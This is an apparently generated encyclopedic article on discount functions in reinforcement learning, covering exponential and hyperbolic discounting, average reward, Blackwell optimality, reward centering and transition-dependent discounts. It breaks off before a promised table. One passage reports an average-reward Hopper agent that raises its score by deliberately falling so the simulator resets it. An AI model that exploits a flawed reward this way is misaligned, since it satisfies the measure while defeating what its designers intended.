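# General and hyperbolic discounting in reinforcement learning agents

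## How reinforcement learning weighs rewards over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn it high numerical rewards. A decision may bring a reward immediately or many steps later, so the agent's designer has to choose how much weight to give later rewards relative to earlier ones. Designers usually discount rewards, giving them less weight the further away they are. Most reinforcement learning systems discount exponentially, which means that each extra step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction. The best-known alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists derived from the choices of people and animals. An agent that uses hyperbolic discounting can make plans that it later abandons.

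### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as an office-cleaning robot reads its state at each time step. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, its battery charge and which rooms are dirty. The robot then chooses an action, such as driving to the kitchen or returning to the charger. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number, perhaps +1 for a clean room and -20 for a flat battery. A policy is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each possible action) to every state. Learning means changing the policy to collect more reward.

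The standard formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of each next state and reward given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on nothing earlier. This condition would fail if the designer left the battery charge out of the robot's state, because two moments with identical readings could have very different futures. Some theoretical work drops the condition, such as *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which lets the agent's choice depend on its whole history of actions, observations and rewards.

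In a task that ends, such as a game of chess, the agent can simply add up its rewards. A continuing task has no natural end, and there the plain sum breaks down. A robot that earns +1 at every step forever has an infinite total, and so does a robot that earns +1 at every second step, so the total cannot rank the better policy above the worse one. Designers therefore use a weighted sum. Write r(n) for the reward that follows the action at step n, and d(t) for the weight on a reward t steps away. The return from step n on is

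G(n) = d(0) r(n) + d(1) r(n+1) + d(2) r(n+2) + …

The function d is the discount function, and by convention d(0) = 1. Only the proportions between the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles every return and doesn't change the ranking of policies. Exponential discounting sets d(t) = γ^t, where the discount factor gamma (γ) is at least 0 and less than 1. When gamma is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and as gamma approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

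Outcomes depend partly on chance, so agents work with expected returns. The value function v(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The action-value function q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. An agent with accurate action values for the best policy can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

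### The Bellman recursion

Exponential weights have a property that most learning algorithms in the field rely on. It takes two lines to derive:

G(n) = r(n) + γ r(n+1) + γ² r(n+2) + γ³ r(n+3) + …

G(n) = r(n) + γ [ r(n+1) + γ r(n+2) + γ² r(n+3) + … ] = r(n) + γ G(n+1)

The return now is the next reward plus γ times the return one step later. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation, v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)], where r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. For the best policy, q(s, a) equals the expected value of r plus γ times the highest action value in s′.

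This lets an agent learn from a single step, without waiting to see all the later rewards. After moving from s to s′ and collecting r, it shifts its estimate v(s) slightly towards r + γ v(s′). Temporal-difference methods learn this way, and Q-learning applies the same idea to action values.

Only the last step, where the square bracket becomes G(n+1), requires exponential weights. Factoring out gamma leaves the weights 1, γ, γ², which are the weights the sum began with. With the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, factoring 1/2 out of the terms after the first leaves 1, 2/3, 1/2, which differ from the original weights. The bracket matches G(n+1) only if the ratio between successive weights is constant. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the economic research, defines constant discounting the same way in a footnote.

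Suppose an agent discounts exponentially with gamma = 0.9 and has stored a value of 9 for the next state. That value could represent a reward of 9 on arrival or a reward of 10 one step later. Both are worth 8.1 from one step further back, so the agent doesn't need to know which it is. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, a stored value of 5 could represent a reward of 5 on arrival or a reward of 10 one step later. From one step further back, the first is worth 2.5 and the second 3.33, so the agent can't compute the earlier state's value from the stored value alone.

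### How far ahead an agent looks

For exponential discounting, the effective horizon is 1/(1 - γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The table shows some discount weights, including one column of hyperbolic weights for comparison.

| Steps away | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.091 |
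| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 0.001 |
| Effective horizon | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |

The horizon, 1/(1 - γ), is the sum of all the weights. With gamma at 0.99, the weights add up to 100, the same total as if the agent gave full weight to the first 100 steps and none to the rest. The weights decline gradually, so about 63 per cent of the total falls within those 100 steps and 37 per cent beyond them. Small changes in gamma near 1 change the horizon a lot, and raising gamma from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it ten times longer. The horizon is measured in steps, so a robot that acts ten times a second with gamma at 0.99 looks about ten seconds ahead.

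Hyperbolic weights drop faster than exponential ones at first and then much more slowly. At 1,000 steps, the hyperbolic weight in the table is about 23 times the weight under a gamma of 0.99. The sum of the hyperbolic weights, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so they have no effective horizon of this kind, and returns can again be infinite.

### Other discount functions

The forms that recur in the literature are these, with β, k, p, H and m as numbers that the designer chooses.

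| Form | Weight on a reward t steps away | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (geometric) | γ^t | 1/(1 - γ) |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt), with k above 0 | infinite |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 if t = 0; βγ^t if t is 1 or more, with β between 0 and 1 | 1 + βγ/(1 - γ) |
| Power | 1/(1 + kt)^p, with p above 1 | finite |
| Constant horizon | 1 if t is below H, otherwise 0 | H |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if the clock time n + t is below m, otherwise 0 | m - n |

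Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a compromise between exponential and hyperbolic discounting. It multiplies the weight of every future reward by an extra factor, β, which is less than 1. After the first step, each weight is γ times the one before it. With β = 0.7 and γ = 0.99, the first four weights are 1, 0.693, 0.686 and 0.679.

Lattimore and Hutter offer power discounting as a replacement for hyperbolic discounting because its weights have a finite sum and, when p is close to 1, it has similar properties. The economists George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had proposed the same family in different notation in 1992, without requiring p to exceed 1. An agent can still use plain hyperbolic weights if the designer restricts it to environments where expected rewards shrink fast enough for the return to exist. The same restriction applies to an agent that does not discount, for which every weight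 is 1.

An agent with a constant horizon of ten steps always counts the rewards in the next ten steps, while an agent with a fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps counts ten more steps at step 990 and five more at step 995. The constant horizon is a sliding discount function, which means it depends only on the delay from the present moment and moves along with the agent. Every form in the table is sliding except the fixed lifetime. The economist Robert Strotz made this distinction in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), using the example of a glass of champagne on 26 September. Its weight may depend on how far off the date is, in which case it probably rises as the day approaches, or on the date being his birthday, in which case it stays the same.

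### A preference reversal, worked through

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 100 that is t steps away and a reward of 110 that is t + 1 steps away. With gamma at 0.9, the earlier reward is worth 100 × 0.9^t and the later one is worth 110 × 0.9^(t + 1), or 99 × 0.9^t, so the agent prefers the earlier reward at every t. With hyperbolic weights and k = 1, the rewards are worth 100/(1 + t) and 110/(2 + t), which are equal at t = 9. The agent then prefers the earlier reward when t is below 9 and the later one when t is above 9.

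| t | Exponential, γ = 0.9: 100 against 110 | Hyperbolic, k = 1: 100 against 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 against 99 | 100 against 55 |
| 5 | 59.0 against 58.5 | 16.7 against 15.7 |
| 9 | 38.7 against 38.4 | 10 against 10 |
| 30 | 4.24 against 4.20 | 3.23 against 3.44 |

Thirty steps before the first reward, the hyperbolic agent ranks the 110 higher and would plan to wait for it. Twenty-five steps later, it ranks the 100 higher, even though the rewards are the same and it has learned nothing new about them. This switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as both come nearer is a preference reversal.

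Whether the agent's choice changes with distance depends on the ratio between successive weights. The agent prefers to wait one more step for 110 instead of taking 100 when that ratio is above 100/110, or about 0.909. Under exponential discounting the ratio is always gamma, so an agent with gamma at 0.9 never waits and an agent with gamma at 0.95 always does. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the ratio is 1/2 for the first step, 10/11 for the tenth and 100/101 for the hundredth, so the agent starts to prefer the 110 after the tenth step. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting with the numbers given earlier (β = 0.7, gamma at 0.99), the agent takes the 100 only when it is available immediately and prefers the 110 at any greater distance.

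### Where the forms came from

Exponential discounting came to reinforcement learning from economics. Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted-utility model in 1937, giving a period k steps ahead the weight (1/(1 + ρ))^k. The rate ρ works like an interest rate, and a gamma of 0.9 corresponds to a ρ of about 11 per cent per step. Fiévet (2022) points out in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson's main concern was how to measure utility. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he disowned any claim that they should. Economists adopted the model anyway, which Frederick and colleagues attribute largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest rather than to evidence. Strotz added in 1955 that, if weights depend only on delay, people keep to their plans only when the discount rate is constant.

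The hyperbolic forms came from psychology. George Ainslie suggested 1/t in 1975, which gives infinite weight to a reward at zero delay. Richard Herrnstein in 1981 and James Mazur in 1987 suggested the version with 1 + kt in the denominator. Experiments with people and pigeons produced reversals like the one above. People who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, though, because subjects in the human and animal studies that Frederick and colleagues cite held both preferences at the same time, and none waited thirty days and then changed their mind. We can infer that they would have done so only if we assume that their discount function moves forward with time, so that they always measure delays from the present.

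Later work weakens the case that people discount hyperbolically. *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, a preregistered study, measured 107 participants' individual discount rates for rewards of £820 and £1,000, then used those rates to predict which pairs of choices would show a reversal. Neither hyperbolic nor exponential models predicted well where reversals occurred. The hyperbolic models predicted somewhat better, but the exponential models generally fitted the observed choices better. The study also allowed for steeper discounting of the smaller reward, a common pattern in human data, and exponential discounting then produces reversals too. A reversal is therefore weak evidence for any particular curve unless the experimenter knows that the same discount function applies to both rewards.

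Engineers need not build agents that discount as people do, and they have mostly kept gamma, though its meaning is less settled. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) observes that the standard treatment makes gamma part of the Markov decision process, and so part of the problem, while researchers have recently tuned it like any other training setting. Gamma can also stand for the chance that the agent survives each step. If gamma is part of the goal, raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 changes what the agent is supposed to do, but if it is a training setting, the only test of the change is whether the agent does better at the task. Whether agents with other discount functions actually reverse their choices as rewards come near is still an open question. The example of 100 against 110 shows that their discount weights allow reversals,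 but a trained agent's choices also depend on how it plans and what values it has learned.

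## Deciding whether discounted return is the goal in a task that never ends

A designer who sets gamma to 0.99 for a warehouse robot may value a delivery now more than the same delivery in ten minutes. Or the designer may want as many deliveries as possible over the robot's working life, and discount only because the undiscounted sum of rewards is infinite. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto argue in section 10.4 of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) that discounted return is the wrong goal for a continuing task when the agent has to approximate its values. Naik, Shariff and colleagues, including Sutton, develop this argument in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019). Both works recommend average reward, the long-run reward per step, as the goal instead.

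### Ranking the policies an agent can represent

Under discounting, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can store a separate action for every state in a table. Large tasks, such as controlling a robot from camera images, have too many states for a table, so designers use function approximation instead. A formula with adjustable numbers, usually a neural network, computes values or actions from the features of a state. A formula of limited size can't represent every policy, and changing its numbers to improve the action in one state often changes the actions in others.

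Suppose a robot can't tell two corridors apart and must turn the same way in both. Its discounted values might be these:

| Policy | Value in corridor A | Value in corridor B |
|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 10 | 4 |
| Always turn right | 6 | 7 |

The ideal policy turns left in A and right in B, but this robot can't represent it. Each of the two policies it can represent is better in one corridor and worse in the other, so the definition of optimality doesn't rank them. Naik and colleagues (2019) argue that this is the usual situation under function approximation. An optimisation problem needs an objective that assigns each policy a single number, but here each policy has one value per state.

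The designer could get a single ranking by averaging the values, with a weight for each state. If corridor A has three quarters of the weight, turning left scores 8.5 and turning right scores 6.25. If corridor A has one quarter, the scores are 5.5 and 6.75. A natural weight for a state in a continuing task is the share of time the agent spends there, but with those weights gamma no longer affects the ranking.

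### Why gamma drops out of the average

For a given policy, write R(s) for the expected next reward in state s, P(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′, and μ(s) for the long-run share of time in s. These shares are stable, which means that the agent arrives in each state as often as it is there:

μ(s′) = Σ_s μ(s) P(s, s′)

The policy's average reward is r̄ = Σ_s μ(s) R(s), and the average of its discounted values is J = Σ_s μ(s) v(s). The Bellman equation gives v(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, s′) v(s′). Putting this into J and regrouping the terms gives

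J = Σ_s μ(s) R(s) + γ Σ_s′ [ Σ_s μ(s) P(s, s′) ] v(s′)

The first sum is r̄. The square bracket equals μ(s′), so the second sum is J again. Therefore

J = r̄ + γJ, and so J = r̄/(1 - γ)

Each policy's score, J, is its average reward divided by 1 - γ, which is the same for every policy. Changing γ rescales all the scores without changing their order, so the policy with the highest J is always the one with the highest average reward.

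The same result follows from considering each time step. If the agent's current state is drawn in the proportions μ, its state at every later step has those proportions too, so the expected reward at every step is r̄. The expected discounted return is therefore r̄ times the sum of the discount weights. Naik and colleagues (2019) point out that this holds for any discount function whose weights have a finite sum. A constant horizon of ten steps gives 10r̄, and quasi-hyperbolic weights give r̄(1 + βγ/(1 - γ)). Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so the identity fails for them unless the designer cuts the sum off after a fixed number of steps.

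### Two loops

An agent might repeatedly return to a state where it chooses to go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 and then 0 on the way back, an average of 0.5 per step. Going right gives 0 and then 2, an average of 1 per step.

The left and right loops each have one state besides the choice state, and the agent's only option there is to return. With gamma at 0.3, the discounted return from the choice state is 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … = 1/(1 - 0.09) = 1.099 for always going left and 2 × 0.3/(1 - 0.09) = 0.659 for always going right.

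| Policy | Choice state | Far state of left loop | Far state of right loop | Average over visited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.099 | 0.330 | 2.330 | 0.714 |
| Always right | 0.659 | 0.198 | 2.198 | 1.429 |

The last column matches the identity, since 0.5/0.7 is 0.714 and 1/0.7 is 1.429. Going left has the higher value in all three states but the lower average, because the two averages cover different states. The agent that goes right spends half its time one step away from a reward of 2, in a state that the agent that goes left never visits.

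An agent that really discounts at 0.3 should go left, and it has no reason to prefer right in any state. Weighting states by how often each policy visits them replaces this discounted preference with one for average reward. The identity is therefore a good reason not to discount when the designer wants a high average reward, but it doesn't show that discounted preferences are incoherent.

Gamma still matters in practice. Q-learning and similar algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so with gamma at 0.3 they learn to go left and earn half the reward they could. Going left is worth 1/(1 - γ²) and going right is worth 2γ/(1 - γ²), so they learn to go right only when gamma is above 0.5. Naik and colleagues (2019) use a similar example, with +1 immediately or +2 after five steps, to warn against assuming that a discounted algorithm maximises average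 reward regardless of gamma.

### Fixing where the agent starts

Discounted reinforcement learning can be posed as an optimisation problem, so the claim that it isn't one is too strong if taken literally. A designer can fix the probability of starting in each state and score each policy by its expected discounted return from the start. Because each policy gets a single score, the designer can rank any set of policies, including those that a neural network can represent.

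Naik and colleagues (2019) consider this objective and reject it because it puts too much weight on the early part of the agent's life. With gamma at 0.99, the first 600 steps get 99.8 per cent of the weight. A robot that acts once a second would be judged almost entirely on its first ten minutes, even if it ran for a year. Under this objective, if the robot with the two corridors starts in A, it should always turn left, however much of the year it later spends in B. This is a reason to choose a different objective, but it doesn't prove that no objective exists. It also doesn't apply if the robot starts each morning from the same charger, but then each day is a separate episode rather than part of a task that never ends.

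Tabular agents avoid the difficulty. When an agent has exact values and can choose any action in every state, one policy is best everywhere, so the designer doesn't need to weight the states. The conflict that Naik and colleagues describe is between discounting and limited policies. But a tabular agent with gamma at 0.3 goes round the left loop forever, so a designer who wants a high average still needs a larger gamma.

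### How close to 1 is close enough

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal for every gamma between some threshold and 1. Such a policy, called Blackwell optimal, also has the highest possible average reward. A designer could therefore keep a discounted algorithm and raise gamma until the discounted optimum is Blackwell optimal. In the two-loop task, any gamma above 0.5 is high enough.

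*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) presents the proof, which relies on the fact that a policy's value in a state is a ratio of two polynomials in gamma. The values of two policies are therefore either equal at every gamma or equal at only finitely many. A finite task has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a highest gamma at which any two of them cross, and above it their ranking stays the same.

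Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every discounted optimum is Blackwell optimal. Below it, the ranking of policies can change repeatedly. In one of their examples, an agent chooses once between three routes that all end in a state with no further rewards. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately. The second gives 6 after one step and -8 after two, so it is worth 6γ - 8γ², which is above 1 only when gamma is between 1/4 and 1/2. The third is worth (8/3)γ - (16/9)γ², which reaches 1 at γ = 3/4 and is lower everywhere else. The first route is the only Blackwell-optimal one, and it is optimal at every gamma from 1/2 upwards. But the first and third routes are tied at 3/4, so an algorithm that runs at that value could return the third, which makes 3/4 the Blackwell discount factor here. Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that the optimum can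 alternate between two policies any number of times, at any chosen values of gamma, so a designer who tries several values and sees no change can't conclude that gamma is high enough.

Even in a tiny task, a gamma that sounds high may be too low to make reaching the goal optimal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes an agent on a line of six positions, with its goal at the far end. Reaching the goal has a discounted cost of 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴, and never reaching it costs 1/(1 - γ). With gamma at 0.9, these costs are about 11.4 and 10, so the agent minimizes discounted cost by staying away from the goal forever. Without discounting, the costs are 15 and infinity, so reaching the goal is optimal.

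Grand-Clément and Petrik give a formula for a gamma that is always high enough. Suppose the task has S states, all the transition probabilities and rewards are fractions with the common denominator m, and no reward's numerator is larger than W in size. Then the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 - η, where

η = 1/(2 N^(N/2 + 2) (L + 1)^N), with N = 2S - 1 and L = 2 S W m^(2S) 4^S

For the two loops, S = 3, W = 2 and m = 1, so N = 5, L = 768 and η is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The formula gives an effective horizon of roughly 7.5 × 10¹⁷ steps, though just over two steps is enough for this task. Double-precision arithmetic would round the corresponding gamma to exactly 1. The bound still matters in theory, because it requires no assumption about how the states connect and implies that planners can find average-optimal policies by solving a discounted problem in polynomial time.

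Later work has tightened the bounds, but the required horizon can still be very long in the worst case. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, compare only policies that differ in a single state, which gives them simpler polynomials and the strongest bounds so far. Their results cover two-player games, which include ordinary Markov decision processes as a special case. They also report earlier proofs that the required horizon can be on the order of 2^(n/3) for a task with n states and random transitions, so adding three states can double it. Some learning algorithms need much more data at long horizons, because the amount they need grows with the cube of 1/(1 - γ).

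The requirement is much milder if transitions are deterministic and the designer wants only the highest average reward. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that a horizon of 8Wn³ steps is then enough, where W is the largest absolute reward. For the two loops this is 432 steps, or a gamma of about 0.998. Calculating either kind of bound requires facts about the task that a learning agent usually lacks. Naik and colleagues (2019) say the same of the threshold itself, and add that most algorithms become less stable as gamma approaches 1. So although Blackwell's theorem guarantees that a suitable gamma exists, it gives the designer of a large system little help in choosing it.

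### When earlier rewards really are better

Sometimes discounted return is the goal. If rewards are sums of money that the owner can invest, a payment today is worth more than the same payment next year, and the interest rate determines gamma. A constant risk that the agent stops working has the same effect. In these cases the two-loop agent with gamma at 0.3 is right to go left, even though its average reward is lower.

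Speed can also be part of the goal. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies discounting to language models that reason in many steps and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. Without discounting, a correct answer gets the same reward after 1,000 steps as after 100. Discounting multiplies the reward by gamma for each extra step, and the paper proves that when a deterministic checker awards 1 or 0 at the end, every Blackwell-optimal policy takes a shortest path. These tasks end, so they don't raise the problem of how to weight states in a task that never does. A designer who wants discounting in a continuing task with function approximation still has to specify which starting states count.

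### Learning from average reward directly

Average-reward methods don't need gamma. They estimate r̄ and learn differential values, which measure how much more or less than average the agent will collect from each state. The Bellman equation becomes

h(s) = E[r - r̄ + h(s′)]

Only differences between the values matter, so any one of them can be set to 0. For the agent that always goes right, r̄ is 1. If the choice state has value 0, the far state of the right loop has value 2 - 1 + 0 = 1, and the far state of the left loop has value 0 - 1 + 0 = -1. At the choice state, going right is then worth 0 - 1 + 1 = 0 and going left is worth 1 - 1 - 1 = -1. The agent therefore chooses the better loop without needing a long enough horizon.

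A temporal-difference learner does the same from experience. After each step it uses its current estimates to compute the error δ = r - r̄ + h(s′) - h(s), then adds a small fraction of δ to both h(s) and r̄. Anton Schwartz published the first reinforcement learning algorithm of this kind in 1993.

Average reward also has drawbacks. Rewards collected in a limited time have no effect on the long-run average, so all three routes in Grand-Clément and Petrik's example have an average reward of 0. A robot that wastes its first year scores as well as one that starts work immediately, provided they later work at the same rate. Blackwell optimality distinguishes such policies. Grand-Clément and Petrik also note that a small change in a policy can cause a large change in its average reward, which makes gradual improvement harder. They add that most recent algorithms need assumptions about how the states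 connect. If a robot can fall into a hole and never climb out, its average reward depends on whether it fell in.

Discounted and average-reward methods may differ less in learning than in theory. *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* shows that, when values are estimated as weighted sums of features, the discounted estimates approach the differential ones (apart from a constant) as gamma approaches 1. If the designer scales the constant feature properly, the two methods also learn in similar ways. The paper suggests that poor scaling may explain some of the advantage that average-reward learning showed in earlier experiments.

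### Reward centering

That constant is a practical problem for discounted agents. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a result in Blackwell's 1962 paper, which splits a discounted value into three parts:

v(s) = r̄/(1 - γ) + h(s) + e(s)

The first part is the same in every state, h(s) is the differential value, and e(s) is an error that shrinks to zero as gamma approaches 1. Only h(s) and e(s) help the agent choose between actions. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with three states in a cycle, where moving from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two moves give 0, so the average reward r̄ is 1 per step.

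| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Value at γ = 0.99 after subtracting r̄/(1 - γ) | 1.01 | -1.01 | -0.01 |

At γ = 0.99, the values of A and B share a constant of 100 and differ by about 2. A neural network with errors of 2 per cent could easily rank them in the wrong order.

Reward centering removes most of the constant by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward before the agent learns from it. The simplest estimate is a running average of past rewards. But algorithms such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, and the running average estimates the average reward of the policy being followed. Naik and colleagues (2024) therefore update the estimate with the temporal-difference error, as average-reward methods do, but still compute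 values with gamma below 1.

Centering also removes the effect of adding a constant to every reward. In a continuing task, adding 100 to every reward does not change how policies rank by average reward, but it adds 100/(1 - γ) to every discounted value. In an episodic task, shifting the rewards can change which policies are best. If an agent in a maze receives -1 for each step until it reaches the exit, it should leave quickly. Subtracting the average makes every reward 0, so all routes become equally good.

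### Experiments on continuing tasks

Naik and colleagues (2024) tested Q-learning on a queueing task in which jobs with rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive and the agent accepts or rejects each one, depending on how many servers are free. They ran each setting 50 times. With gamma at 0.9, the typical learned value late in training was 26.57 without centering and 0.12 with it. The values were 267.91 and 0.42 at 0.99, and 1,434.47 and 0.51 at 0.999. The uncentered values at 0.9 and 0.99 imply an average reward of about 2.7, so the uncentered value at 0.999 should have been near 2,700. The agent had probably learned only about half of that by the end of training. The uncentered agent performed worse at high gammas, while the centered agent's performance improved all the way to gamma = 1.

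Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, ran a larger test with 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games. They trained with discounted algorithms but judged the results by average reward. On the robot tasks they compared DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, with ten runs of three million steps for each combination. Raising gamma from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the final average reward in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, although four of the drops were under 1 per cent. The table gives the percentage change, relative to a policy of random actions, for the five tasks in which the simulator stood the robot up again after a fall.

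| Robot | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | -12 | +1 | -9 | -17 |
| Ant | -14 | -16 | -9 | -34 |
| Hopper | -8 | -9 | -8 | -29 |
| Humanoid | -75 | -53 | -68 | -42 |
| Walker2d | -14 | -4 | -16 | -37 |

Adding 100 to every reward did more damage. Results fell in 59 of the 60 combinations, and some agents did worse than acting at random. These failures come from the learning process, since neither change should make a perfect agent worse by this measure.

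Centering raised the average reward over training by 51 per cent for DDPG, 22 per cent for TD3, 158 per cent for SAC and 9 per cent for PPO, averaged over the 15 robot tasks. Most of SAC's gain came from one task, Swimmer, and without it the average is about 7 per cent. On the Atari games, DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, gained about 11 per cent. Centering removed the harm from shifted rewards. Wan and colleagues found that a gamma very close to 1 still hurt performance in many of the robot tasks, though much less than without centering. *Reward Centering* reported no such loss on its smaller tasks, so its results don't fully carry over to harder problems.

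Maximizing average reward can also expose faults in the reward function. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, added an average-reward estimate to SAC and trained the agent on Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forwards. In most runs the new agent earned a higher average reward than ordinary SAC, but it did so by diving forwards, falling over and letting the simulator stand it up again. It collected less than 1,000 in reward between falls, which is about what the robot gets for standing still. The original reward function penalized falls by ending the episode. When Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant reward for staying upright and subtracted 500 for each fall, the agent hopped as well as ordinary SAC. Across the tasks they tested, the new agent was also less sensitive to gamma, especially near 1.

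## Making the discount depend on the state or the transition

So far gamma has been one number for the whole task, but a designer can instead give each transition its own factor. A transition is one step of the task, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. A delivery robot might have a factor of 1 while it drives, 0.5 when it hands over a parcel and 0 when its shift ends. The weight of a reward is then the product of the factors for the transitions before it, so it depends on what happens before the reward as well as how long the reward takes to arrive.

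### The recursion with varying factors

Write f(n) for the factor of the transition that the agent makes at step n. The return is

G(n) = r(n) + f(n) r(n+1) + f(n) f(n+1) r(n+2) + …

G(n) = r(n) + f(n) [ r(n+1) + f(n+1) r(n+2) + … ] = r(n) + f(n) G(n+1)

If the next three discount factors are 0.9, 0.5 and 1, a reward three steps away has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45. Every reward after the first is multiplied by the first factor, so the return equals the first reward plus that factor times the return from the next step. The Bellman equation therefore becomes v(s) = E[r + f v(s′)], where f is the factor for the transition from s to s′. A temporal-difference learner only has to replace gamma with the factor for the latest transition.

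A transition with a discount factor of 0 ends an episode. All rewards after it have weight 0, even if the agent carries on from a new starting point. A constant gamma is the special case in which all the factors are equal.

If every discount factor is 1, the return can be infinite. In a finite task where the agent keeps returning to every state, the return is finite if at least one transition the agent makes has a factor below 1. Suppose a robot cleans three rooms in a cycle, earns 1 for each, and has a factor of 0.5 after the third room and 1 elsewhere. The value v before the first room satisfies v = 3 + 0.5v, so v = 6. The agent has to keep returning to every state because a robot that could get trapped in a loop where all the factors are 1 might still collect an infinite return there.

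The identity J = r̄/(1 - γ) also fails when the factor varies, because a factor that differs between transitions can't come out of the sum. In the two-loop task, if going right has a factor of 0 and every other transition has a factor of 0.9, always going left has an average value of 5 over the states it visits, and always going right has an average value of 1. Yet always going right has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.5. Varying the factor therefore changes the goal, even under the weighting that made a constant gamma irrelevant.

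### One description for episodic and continuing tasks

Richard Sutton let the discount factor depend on the state in a 1995 paper on predictive models that mix several time scales. Sutton and colleagues' Horde architecture (2011) runs many learners, called demons, on one stream of experience. Each demon has its own rewards and discount factors, so it makes its own prediction about the future. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) extended the discount factor from states to transitions. It also separated the environment, which determines what can happen, from the task, which includes the rewards and discount factors.

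A row of three positions shows why the transition matters. The agent receives a reward of -1 per step, and going right from the third position ends the episode and returns the agent to the first. White gives that transition a discount factor of 0 and all the others a factor of 1. If the agent always goes right, the values of the three positions are -3, -2 and -1, which correctly equal the total reward left in the episode.

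A discount factor that depends only on the state the agent enters gives the wrong values here. Putting the 0 on the first position also removes future rewards when the agent steps left from the middle, so the total penalty from that step onward appears to be 1 instead of 4. Putting it on the third position makes the total penalty for going right from the middle appear to be 1 instead of 2. The designer can fix this by inserting an extra state into every transition, but White calculates that a task with n states and A actions may then need An² + n states, which is 21 for three positions and two actions.

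White's larger example is a taxi on a small grid, which pays 1 for most steps and a little extra for turning. The turning cost doubles when a passenger is on board, so the taxi should approach the passenger from a direction that suits the rest of the journey. White computed the best policy under several discounts:

| Discount | Result on the illustrated journey |
|---|---|
| 0.1 at pickup, 0.99 elsewhere | total reward of -7.7 |
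| 0 at pickup | total reward of -8 |
| 0 for being at the pickup point with the passenger | passenger never delivered |

With a factor of 0 at pickup, the taxi ignores how its approach will reduce later rewards. A factor of 0.1 counts a tenth of the later value, which is enough to correct the approach. The state-based version fails badly because the taxi can return to the pickup point repeatedly and cut off its future negative rewards each time.

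White also tried constant gammas, and with several of them the taxi never got close enough to pick up or drop off a passenger. White attributes this to numerical imprecision and says a constant gamma should in theory find the same route as the factor of 0.1. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that varying the discount factor can make a task easier to solve than that a task may require it.

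Most of the theory for a constant discount still holds when the discount depends on the state or the transition. White proves that when an agent estimates values as weighted sums of features, the error of the learned values is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest error the features allow. For a random policy in the taxi task and the simplest temporal-difference method, that multiple is about 91 with episodic discount factors and 100 with a constant gamma of 0.99.

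### A task that no constant gamma fits

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example in which a constant gamma fails even with perfect arithmetic. An agent walks forever along a cliff on a high, middle or low path. It can drop one level at a time but can't climb back. The designer assigns a utility to each plan, and the last column shows the values that result when gamma is 0.9 and the rewards are chosen to match as many utilities as possible.

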